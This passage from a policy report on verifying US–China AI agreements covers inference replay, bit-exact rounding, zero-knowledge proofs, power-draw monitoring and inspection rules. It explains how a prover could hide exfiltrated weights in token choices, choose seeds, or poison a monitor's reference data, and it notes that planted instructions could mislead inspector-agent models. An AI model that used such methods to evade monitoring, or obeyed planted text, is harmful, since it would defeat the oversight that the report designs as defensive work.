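The whole environment might fit in three racks, but it needs much tighter security than a pod. A leak of a few kilobits per second from a pod may be tolerable. In this environment, machines that the verifier controls handle the prover's weights and customers' messages, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A small room is easier to guard than a data centre, but every monitored site would need its own unless sites shared one, which would mean moving secret data out of the building. Cankaya doesn't settle whether sites should share a room, or how to install and power the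 computers securely.

Replaying a large model takes fast AI chips, and a verifier may have none that it trusts. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts can then supervise an untrusted fast one. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs of the declared computation and compares the result with the output that the prover recorded. The fast computer can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded output. The comparison is simple enough to run on a circuit that experts could check mathematically. TrustGuard, a research prototype that Cankaya cites, needed 3,543 lines of hardware code for a circuit that checks another processor's work.

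Screening for forbidden uses, such as helping someone run a fraud, takes judgement, whereas a computer can check exactly whether a model is on the approved list. Cankaya suggests giving the screening to "inspector agents", language models that read the record and return a verdict. In one published protocol, the agent can answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, so its answer reveals very little. But the record could contain instructions meant to mislead the agent, and nobody has shown that such agents can withstand attacks by a determined state.

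### Why a replay may not match

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then chooses a token using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model with the same seed should produce the same reply, but often it doesn't, because computers round their results.

A computer that rounds to three significant digits can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time in parallel groups, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together (the batch size).

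These differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but occasionally one of them changes a word. Suppose the program writes "big" if the random number is below 0.6 and "large" if it is above. When the random number is almost exactly 0.6, a slight shift in the calculated probability can change the choice.

A verifier that required exact matches would reject some honest replies. If it tolerates mismatches, a dishonest prover can use them to send hidden data, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The reply still reads normally, and the tap hashes it correctly. Active wardens don't prevent this because they don't change the wording.

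Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues present a way to limit this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Their method estimates how likely an honest run with the recorded seed would have been to produce each token, allowing for rounding. "Large" is a plausible replacement for "big" only if the random number was very close to 0.6, so most substitutions are easy to detect. The check is also faster than generating the reply again, because the computer can process all the recorded tokens in one pass. They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity it would have without checks, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

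Cankaya and colleagues turned this result into an estimate for a large site. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so the choice of one token can carry at most about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second,

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

or 40 megabits. A one-terabyte model could leave in under three days. The same rate could carry more than 2 million secret tokens per second, about 0.6% of the site's output.

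This is a worst case, since it requires every chip to be busy, the prover to control every reply, and its accomplices to collect them all. The 0.5% is also an upper limit measured on one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently. But 40 megabits is about 20,000 times what the prover could send by varying the number of packets in each window on a 100-gigabit link, so the wording of replies is the route to close first.

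If the prover can choose seeds freely, it can generate a reply with many seeds and keep one whose wording happens to carry its message. A replay with the recorded seed would match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues get tighter limits if the person receiving the message doesn't know the seed, but choosing among seeds is a separate problem. The coin-flip protocol that supplies the warden's random numbers could probably supply the seeds too.

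The later paper *DiFR* (2025), by several of the same researchers, finds that token checks reliably detect a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but only for the batch as a whole, not for each reply. If the prover also records a compressed sample of the model's activations, a single token can reveal small changes, such as storing the weights less precisely. A verifier that repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a type of test that remains valid however often the verifier checks the results.

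### Reproducing every bit

Ideally, there would be no mismatches to tolerate. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the unpredictable order in which an AI chip's parallel parts finish rarely stops it from repeating its results. This contradicts a common belief described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). In Cankaya's tests, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models, gave results identical to the last bit under the same conditions, as did different chips of the same hardware model. The exceptions were some language models with weights stored as integers, because one routine added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Switching to another routine solved the problem.

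The prover therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divides the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it adds one number per step.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four NVIDIA chips, including the H100, round numbers. In one test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block, one of the model's main components.

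Rounding can then help reveal undeclared requests. If a server processed 33 requests together but the prover declared only 32, the replay may round differently. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and with prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected prompt processing. DeepSeek has released software that gives the same result at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. It makes replay easier but removes this clue, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on batch size.

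The amount of computation looks manageable. By Cankaya's figures, the arithmetic alone for 3,200 replays of about 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would keep about three high-end server processors busy for a day. Imitating the rounding multiplies the work by at least ten, so the verifier would need about 30 processors. Checking ten times as many texts, each 100,000 tokens long, would take thousands.

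Exact replay can expose hidden messages only in the replies it checks. If the prover replaced 0.1% of the replies from those 200,000 chips with pure data, at 17 bits per token, it could still send nearly 7 megabits per second. Moving a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about two weeks. Checking 3,200 random replies would have a 96% chance of finding a replaced one, so daily checks would almost certainly expose the theft before it finished, although a short message could get out before the first check.

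The evidence is still limited because the imitation program covers only NVIDIA chips and models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some. Cankaya did get identical results when rerunning several models of the second type, and expects the program to extend to them. Training is harder because some of its standard routines add results in the order they arrive. Developers can choose alternatives that don't, and DeepSeek already prefers them.

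### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay still requires the prover to let the verifier's computers handle its data, even if they are in a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Here the statement has the form

C(x, w) = y

where *C* is a public calculation, *x* is the public input, *y* is the public output, and *w* is everything the prover wants to keep secret, such as the model's weights. The prover produces a proof that it knows some *w* that makes the equation hold, and the verifier checks the proof on its own computer.

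Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token and rule the method out for everyday use. Cankaya is more optimistic, because the prover would need to prove only a random sample, and one proof could cover a whole request in a single pass. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip site, would produce about 11,000. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests were false.

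Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the models zkLLM was tested on, and many requests are now longer than 2,048 tokens. But Cankaya also cites a survey by Sheybani and colleagues, which suggests that specialised hardware could make proofs 10 to 100 times faster.

Besides being slow, these proofs work with whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounding, and data can still be hidden in the wording of replies. Nobody has yet run an imitation of the rounding inside a proof. Most proof systems also make the model's architecture public, though a company may consider it a trade secret. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a second plan, to adopt if they improve.

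| | Replay with tolerance | Exact replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computers handle the secret data | Every party's | Every party's | The prover's only |
| Hiding room in a checked reply | About 0.1 bits per token | None from rounding | Some, because rounding differs |
| Processors for 3,200 checks a day | Similar work to the original computation | About 30 server processors (100 billion weights per token) | About 30 A100s (13 billion weights) |
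| Largest model in the tests cited | 30 billion weights | 4 billion, for the imitation program | 13 billion weights |

### Work that barely shows in the traffic

Replay can account for every packet that left the site and still miss a secret job with a very short answer. Cankaya and colleagues consider such jobs the main risk left once a gateway is in place. For example, the prover could test 10,000 weapon designs and smuggle out the number of the best one in only 14 bits, so evidence of such work has to come from the machines themselves.

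The verifier could add a test to the memory wipes that an agreement might require anyway. After filling a machine's memory with random data, the verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the prover has kept some of the space for a secret job, it will be missing some pieces. For example, a 100-gigabyte model hidden in a pod with 20 terabytes of chip memory takes up 0.5% of the space, so 600 requests would expose it with about 95% probability. The data have to be truly random, because the prover could compress patterned data to free up room.

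The prover might store the missing pieces elsewhere and fetch them when asked, so the verifier also times the answers. Cankaya gives about 0.1 microseconds for reading a server's main memory, 1 to 2 for reading from another server over a fast network, and 3 to 6 for reading from a very fast disk. In principle, the verifier can tell these apart with a timer close to the server, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that distinguishes one server's memory from another's over a network. Disconnecting the servers from each other during the check would be more reliable.

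Wiping a pod's working memory by filling it would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. The pod can't serve customers during a wipe, which limits how often the verifier can do one. Disks also have spare capacity that ordinary commands don't reach, and it is unclear how much a prover could hide there. Even a perfect wipe shows only that the memory is clean at that moment. It deletes a secretly trained model, but it can't stop the prover from running a short job between wipes.

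### Measuring the current

Measuring a chip's electricity supply can provide evidence about its workload throughout the day, without reading any data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one NVIDIA H200 chip at Amodo Design. The sensor, a Rogowski coil, loops around a power cable and responds to changes in the current. It took about 200,000 readings per second and recorded 23.4 hours in total. The chip ran a very small language model, with 168 million weights.

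In earlier studies, software trained to distinguish training from inference was 97 to 98% accurate, but it did much worse against some disguises it had never seen. Kimpson instead recorded only permitted activity: reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. A program learned what this activity looks like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways:

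- alternating it with inference
- running it alongside inference
- varying the timing of its steps
- padding it with other work
- lowering the chip's power limit

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training. In a continuous test, it raised an alarm when three of five successive recordings looked wrong. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. The shortest period lasted about five seconds.

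One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy chip could be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean roughly 23,000 an hour at a site with 200,000 chips. The verifier could monitor a random sample of chips, or use the alarms only to decide which records to replay.

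#### A bad reference recording

The more serious weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson used one part of it to train the program on permitted work and another to set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of permitted recordings would exceed. The prover controls the chip while both parts are recorded, so a mistake or a trick can ruin the check without anyone noticing.

| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on permitted work |
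|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 periods detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Contains only reply generation | Flagged, but the alarm was usually on already | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Same, but with idle time also used to set the threshold | All 188 periods missed | None |
| Complete, with 90 seconds of training mixed into 28 minutes of threshold recordings | The best-hidden run missed entirely | Fewer than before |

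In the second row, the verifier can at least see from the constant alarms that something is wrong. The last two cases are far more dangerous because the monitor appears to work perfectly. In the last case, just over 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold were of training, which was enough to raise the threshold to the level of training.

The verifier can test the monitor by openly running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would expose the failure in the third row but not the failure in the last row, where the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The test therefore has to use training disguised as well as the prover could manage. It would be safer to prevent the prover from running any undeclared work during the recording. The verifier might do this by wiping the chip's memory first and then replaying all the work declared for that half hour.

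Kimpson also didn't test disguises that adapt to the detector, or a diluted form of LoRA training, the disguise that had caused earlier studies the most trouble. Even without these, the best-hidden training run scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. A real site would also run many models under changing loads, each of which would need its own reference recordings.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Unrelated scientific work triggered it almost constantly, and so did a training run that discarded all its results. Secret inference might not trigger it, since answering a hidden customer should draw much the same current as answering a declared one. To catch that, the verifier would have to compare the total work done with what the prover declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson and two colleagues, examines how much hidden work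 is possible at a given power reading. According to Kimpson, the limit on hidden work becomes much tighter once the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much power it needs.

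## Negotiating access and deciding what a failed check means

An alarm or a failed replay could mean that the prover cheated, but a broken chip or a clerical error can produce the same result. The parties have to agree beforehand on how they will determine the cause, because a government already accused of cheating will distrust any procedure its accuser proposes. They also have to agree on access, since investigators who can't enter the building or open the server have little chance of settling a dispute.

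### Sites, links and exemptions

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what an agreement between the United States and China might contain. Each state would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit under rules that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Other countries that host the chips would have to cooperate.

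This agreement would give warning of large training runs without limiting them, so it is probably among the easier ones to accept. Negotiators would still have to define a covered chip, a large cluster and a single training run. They would then choose which links to monitor based on the promise they need to check. Traffic between pods matters most for a promise about training, while a rule that allows only approved models requires taps on storage links and at the edge. Amodo Design wants companies and governments to decide which promises they most need to check, because some verification tools can check only one of them.

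Military and intelligence computing may be the hardest item to negotiate. If the agreement exempts it, a state can move its secret work to exempt sites. Even a small exemption could matter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 1% of a site with 200,000. If the agreement covers it, foreign inspectors will come close to war plans and intelligence files. As one compromise, states could declare the number of exempt chips, keep them in separate buildings and put an interconnect limit on every pod. The armed forces could then run models on encrypted data that nobody else reads, but conventional training across pods would be very slow.

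The two governments have already made some statements about military AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on a November 2024 agreement about AI in nuclear command and control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Network monitoring would not help to check these statements, because a tap can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

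At the sites the agreement covers, the parties need rules on what inspectors may see. Amodo Design recommends choosing a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check. The prover would withhold its model weights, training data, customer data, evaluation tests and unrelated details of the installation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove papers, cover displays and log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive room. In a data centre, inspectors come to examine the computers themselves, so an AI agreement would also have to specify who may open a server, who removes its disks and who may look at the screen.

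### The parties' own inspectors or an institution's

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares this arrangement with others in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

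They distinguish three kinds of inspector: the parties' own, those of an organisation that the treaty creates, and those of an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's 4.9%. Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. These percentages seem to count mechanisms instead of treaties, since 58 out of 61 and 18 out of 38 would match them, and 61 and 38 add up to 99. If so, a treaty counts once for each of its mechanisms.

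An agreement between the United States and China alone would follow precedent if each sent its own inspectors. This arrangement also suits equipment designed for two parties that trust nobody else. But the database shows only what states chose, not which arrangement caught more violations.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI will need a multilateral treaty with a new organisation, modelled on the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hundreds of pairs of states can't easily inspect each other, and a government would find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political. But an institution would not solve the equipment problem, because either party could still suspect its staff or suppliers. It might work better for the two parties to handle the equipment and a neutral chair to record the results.

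The database also shows that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. A US–China system of permanent taps would therefore combine remote monitoring with mutual inspection, which has rarely been done. However, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national intelligence methods come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Negotiators could copy these clauses to help find undeclared data centres, which taps cannot detect.

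### Who pays, and who replaces a broken tap

The parts would cost roughly 1% of the price of a site, based on the estimates for taps and enclosures. Staff would add to that. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A permanent team of thirty, as at Votkinsk, would therefore cost $2.4 to $3.9 million a year on inspectors' pay, or $15 to $90 million on engineers' pay. Even $90 million is about 1% of the price of xAI's Colossus 1. Recruiting enough inspectors may be harder than paying them. The world's 15 million H100-equivalent chips would fill 75 sites of 200,000 chips each. With thirty inspectors per site, that would require 2,250 people, while the chemical weapons organisation has about 100 inspectors.

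Storage adds to the cost, because Cankaya and colleagues require the prover to keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement demands. At 600 gigabits per second, the user traffic of a 200,000-chip site is about 2.4 million terabytes a year. Most of this is repeated labels, which should compress well, but the prover will still want a short retention period, while the verifier will want a long one so that it can recheck old records with better tests.

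The simplest way to share costs would be for each state to pay for the equipment on its own territory and the inspectors it sends abroad. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it would pay more for equipment and China would have to send more inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state pays for verifying the destruction of its own weapons. The convention's members can also consider charging a state that requests an abusive inspection, and a similar rule might discourage unfounded complaints under an AI agreement.

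Broken equipment is a harder problem than money. If a pod may keep running without its tap, the prover can break the tap whenever it wants privacy, but if the pod has to stop, the verifier can shut down a rival's pod by supplying taps that fail. The parties could store jointly inspected spares at the site under both sides' seals and draw one at random when a tap fails. A grace period of perhaps an hour, during which the pod could answer users but not load a new model, would limit the owner's losses. Two taps on each important link would make gaps in monitoring rare.

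The agreement must also work for new generations of hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The parties therefore need a way to revise technical details without negotiating a new treaty. New START gave its joint commission this power, provided the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations.

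### Secrets, targets and the leader's advantage

Governments may object that inspection will expose their secrets. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access a state needs to judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Engineers can reply that the verifier receives only hashes and verdicts. This is a good answer to the fear of losing model weights, but it is less convincing for other information, because the volume of hashes shows how busy a site is and inspectors will remember what they saw. Daley adds that better analysis increases the risk of exposure, because software that finds a hidden training run in sparse records can also uncover information the prover never agreed to reveal.

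Some American arguments for talking to China will not reassure the Chinese government, and Chinese officials who worry about spying could quote them to support their concern. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials recommend AI safety talks partly because the talks would give the US government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

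Inspections could also help an enemy choose targets. Large data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside, so listing their addresses in an agreement would reveal little. A full link inventory is much more sensitive, since it shows which fibres and power feeds a saboteur should cut. The prover could keep the inventory on site and give the verifier only its hash. Inspectors would then draw entries at random and compare them with the cables. They would still learn part of the layout, and over many visits they could learn most of it.

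The objection that monitoring favours one side is harder to answer with engineering. Daley points out that a state that expects a lasting monopoly from a small lead has no reason to give its rival warning. The state that is behind may fear that a limit on training will make its disadvantage permanent. AsiaOne reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and that he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. In a single report, the American think tank IFP recommends both preparing verification measures with China and tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Each recommendation may make sense to Washington, but Beijing could reasonably see the controls as the real policy.

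Monitoring is more attractive if neither government is sure how long a lead will last. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause as well. Verification could reduce that doubt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make it central to their draft treaty because they assume that the parties, led by the United States and China, do not trust each other. But verification, as Daley puts it, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and better taps will not change the mind of a government that wants to race.

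### Three inspections or seven

Governments that want an agreement can still fail to agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, but Daley uses the gap between three and seven to sum up the whole dispute. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

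Suppose that instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 10% chance of finding it with seven visits and about a 4% chance with three. Both chances are low, and a government can't use seismology to decide which is enough. As Daley explains, each number of visits was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and each extra visit was another opportunity for espionage.

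An AI agreement would contain many such numbers, including the data-rate cap, the permitted leakage, the number of visits and the number of faults to tolerate. Some will be easier to compromise on than others. Suppose one side wants 3,000 random replays a day and the other offers 1,000. If the prover misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,000 checks a day have a 95% chance of exposing it on the first day, while 1,000 a day take three days to reach the same chance. The parties are then arguing about a two-day delay, which matters little for a training run that lasts months. Negotiators could avoid some disputes by first agreeing how soon they need to discover a violation of a given size, then letting engineers calculate the number of checks.

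Visits by people are more like the inspections of 1963, because each one exposes the host. A trial period might help, with few visits at first and an agreed date for reviewing the number.

### Suspicion over chips

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and asserted that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA had no way to prove that its chips did not contain these features.

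American suspicion is about where the chips end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared five ways to track chips: inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and automatic location checks. The team judged that only in-person inspections and one type of automatic check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

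In that automatic check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the reply came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone has copied the chip's key to a nearer machine. Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the automatic check did. The team still recommends inspections for following up suspicious cases.

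Location checks could support a treaty by showing that declared chips have stayed at declared sites, but they wouldn't show what the chips are connected to. The larger problem is that the American proposal gives information about chips abroad only to the American government, which is close to what the Chinese regulator complained about. For the arrangement to be reciprocal, servers from both states would have to take the measurements, and Chinese-made chips would need the same function.

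Relations have not eased since then. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries.

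### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not announced any agreement to monitor data centres or inspect each other's hardware.

The talks began with a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The parties kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, after the presidents met at the White House, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.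 ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

The American government wants cooperation on specific risks without general rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. President Trump has been reluctant to add restrictions that might weaken the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen meeting.

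China has called more openly for safeguards. President Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The Chinese account does not mention verification. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and its foreign ministry described talks with Washington as an addition to that channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). China's support for human control therefore does not yet amount to support for foreign inspectors in its data centres.

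Even the incident channel is unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November, examines verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It calls for research on methods that both countries can trust, and acknowledges that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.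 IFP proposes building a fully verifiable data centre and preparing verification measures through the existing dialogue. The start-up Lucid Computing already runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

A joint experiment of that kind might be a realistic next step, because neither government would have to open a working data centre or accept a limit on AI. It would also produce figures that negotiators don't yet have, such as how often compliant equipment fails a check.

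### How often an honest site fails a check

The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A monitored AI site might undergo that many automated checks in a day, so even a very low error rate would produce regular false alarms.

Hardware faults are one source of failed checks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips has about 96 faults a day. In most cases the chip probably stops and technicians replace it, which doesn't affect the verifier. But a failing chip may first produce some wrong results, or a crash may destroy part of a record. Suppose that each failure spoils 1,000 replies. If every chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and a reply has 1,000 tokens, the site sends about 35 billion replies a day, and one in 360,000 is spoiled. Missing software details and errors in the manifest would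 cause more failed checks.

For a round figure, assume that one honest record in 100,000 fails its check. With 3,000 checks a day, the expected number of innocent mismatches is

3,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = about 11 a year

At one in 10,000, it would be about 110. These rates are assumptions, and only measurements at working data centres can replace them.

Eleven mismatches a year can't all lead to accusations, but the parties can learn from how they are spread. If mismatches occur independently and average *m* a day, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−m). The table compares an honest site with two sites where the prover misreports some of its records.

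| Mismatches in one day | Honest site | 0.01% of records misreported | 0.1% misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3% | 28% | 95% |
| At least 2 | 0.04% | 4% | 81% |
| At least 3 | 0.0004% | 0.5% | 58% |

A single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. An honest site has two or more on the same day only about once in six years, so that result deserves prompt attention. Across 75 inspected sites, though, there would be about 820 innocent mismatches a year, and an honest site would have two or more on the same day about a dozen times a year.

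Real faults are not independent. A faulty software update could cause hundreds of mismatches at an honest site in one afternoon, which this calculation treats as practically impossible. A cluster of mismatches therefore shows that they have a common cause, but that cause may be innocent. The parties can use the number of mismatches to decide how urgently to investigate, but not what to conclude.

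The parties also cannot ignore eleven mismatches a year. A prover that knew about this allowance could misreport one record in 100,000, which would raise the yearly total to about 22, and that increase would take months to distinguish from chance. One in 100,000 of the site's replies is about 350,000 a day, enough to run a substantial service in secret. The parties should therefore investigate every mismatch, even though most will be harmless.

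### From a second replay to a consultation

The parties could deal with mismatches in four steps, each revealing more about the prover's work than the last. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Step | What happens | What the prover reveals | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The computers in the evaluation environment run the check again on different chips | Nothing new | One day |
| Disclose more | The prover supplies logs and settings; the verifier draws 300 more records from the same server | More data, but only inside the environment | One week |
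| Joint examination | Technicians from both sides test the server, the tap and the cables | Some hardware, under managed access | One month |
| Consultation | Officials review the evidence and agree on a remedy | An agreed summary | Two months |

Suppose a reply fails its check on a Tuesday. Repeating the check gives the same result, so the fault is probably in the original record and not in the evaluation environment. The parties seal the server so that no one can repair or alter it. Of the 300 extra records they check, 12 also fail, all from one chip whose log shows memory errors since Monday. Technicians run the chip under observation, and it makes the same mistakes. The parties close the case without involving diplomats.

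If the chip works correctly and the failed replies all went to one customer, the innocent explanation looks much weaker. If 1% of the server's records are false, the 300 extra checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one further violation. A prover that cheated only once would probably pass them, leaving the original mismatch unexplained.

Sealing a server for a month is affordable. Cankaya puts the lost sales from an idle pod of 32 servers at $100,000 a day, which is about $3,100 a day per server, or $94,000 a month. Eleven such cases a year would cost about $1 million at a site worth $9.3 billion. Sealing a whole pod each time would cost 32 times as much, so the parties should try to trace the fault to a single server early.

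#### Working out who is responsible

A mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it. The prover may have cheated and then damaged a chip as an excuse. The verifier may have tampered with its tap or its computer to justify a closer look at the prover's hardware. A third country might have sabotaged the equipment to make the two accuse each other.

Dated evidence can rule out some of these explanations. The prover could send the verifier a hash of its repair log every evening. A fault is a believable excuse if the log recorded it before the verifier picked the record, but it deserves more suspicion if it appears only after the challenge. Both parties should also keep their own copies of the tap's hashes, with the times they arrived. If the copies differ, the problem lies somewhere between the tap and the two recorders, so technicians can start looking there.

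The three clusters in the evaluation environment help in a similar way. If only the verifier's cluster reports a failure, the verifier's hardware is examined before the prover has to disclose anything more. If only the prover's cluster reports a match, the investigation continues. Agreement between the verifier's cluster and the third party's is fairly strong evidence, provided the verifier hasn't influenced the third party.

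Some cases will stay unexplained. The parties could record these without assigning blame and keep a running total for each site. A total well above the expected number would justify more checks and, eventually, a consultation about the pattern as a whole.

### How arms-control disputes have gone

Parties to arms-control treaties have usually taken disputes to private consultations. The United States and the Soviet Union created a commission for this in 1972, and later treaties, including New START, had similar bodies. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes such a body for AI incidents, with technical officials and industry representatives in its subgroups and a review after each incident. Its structure would follow an existing agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss encounters at sea. A body like this could also handle failed checks,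 although IAPS designed it for incidents.

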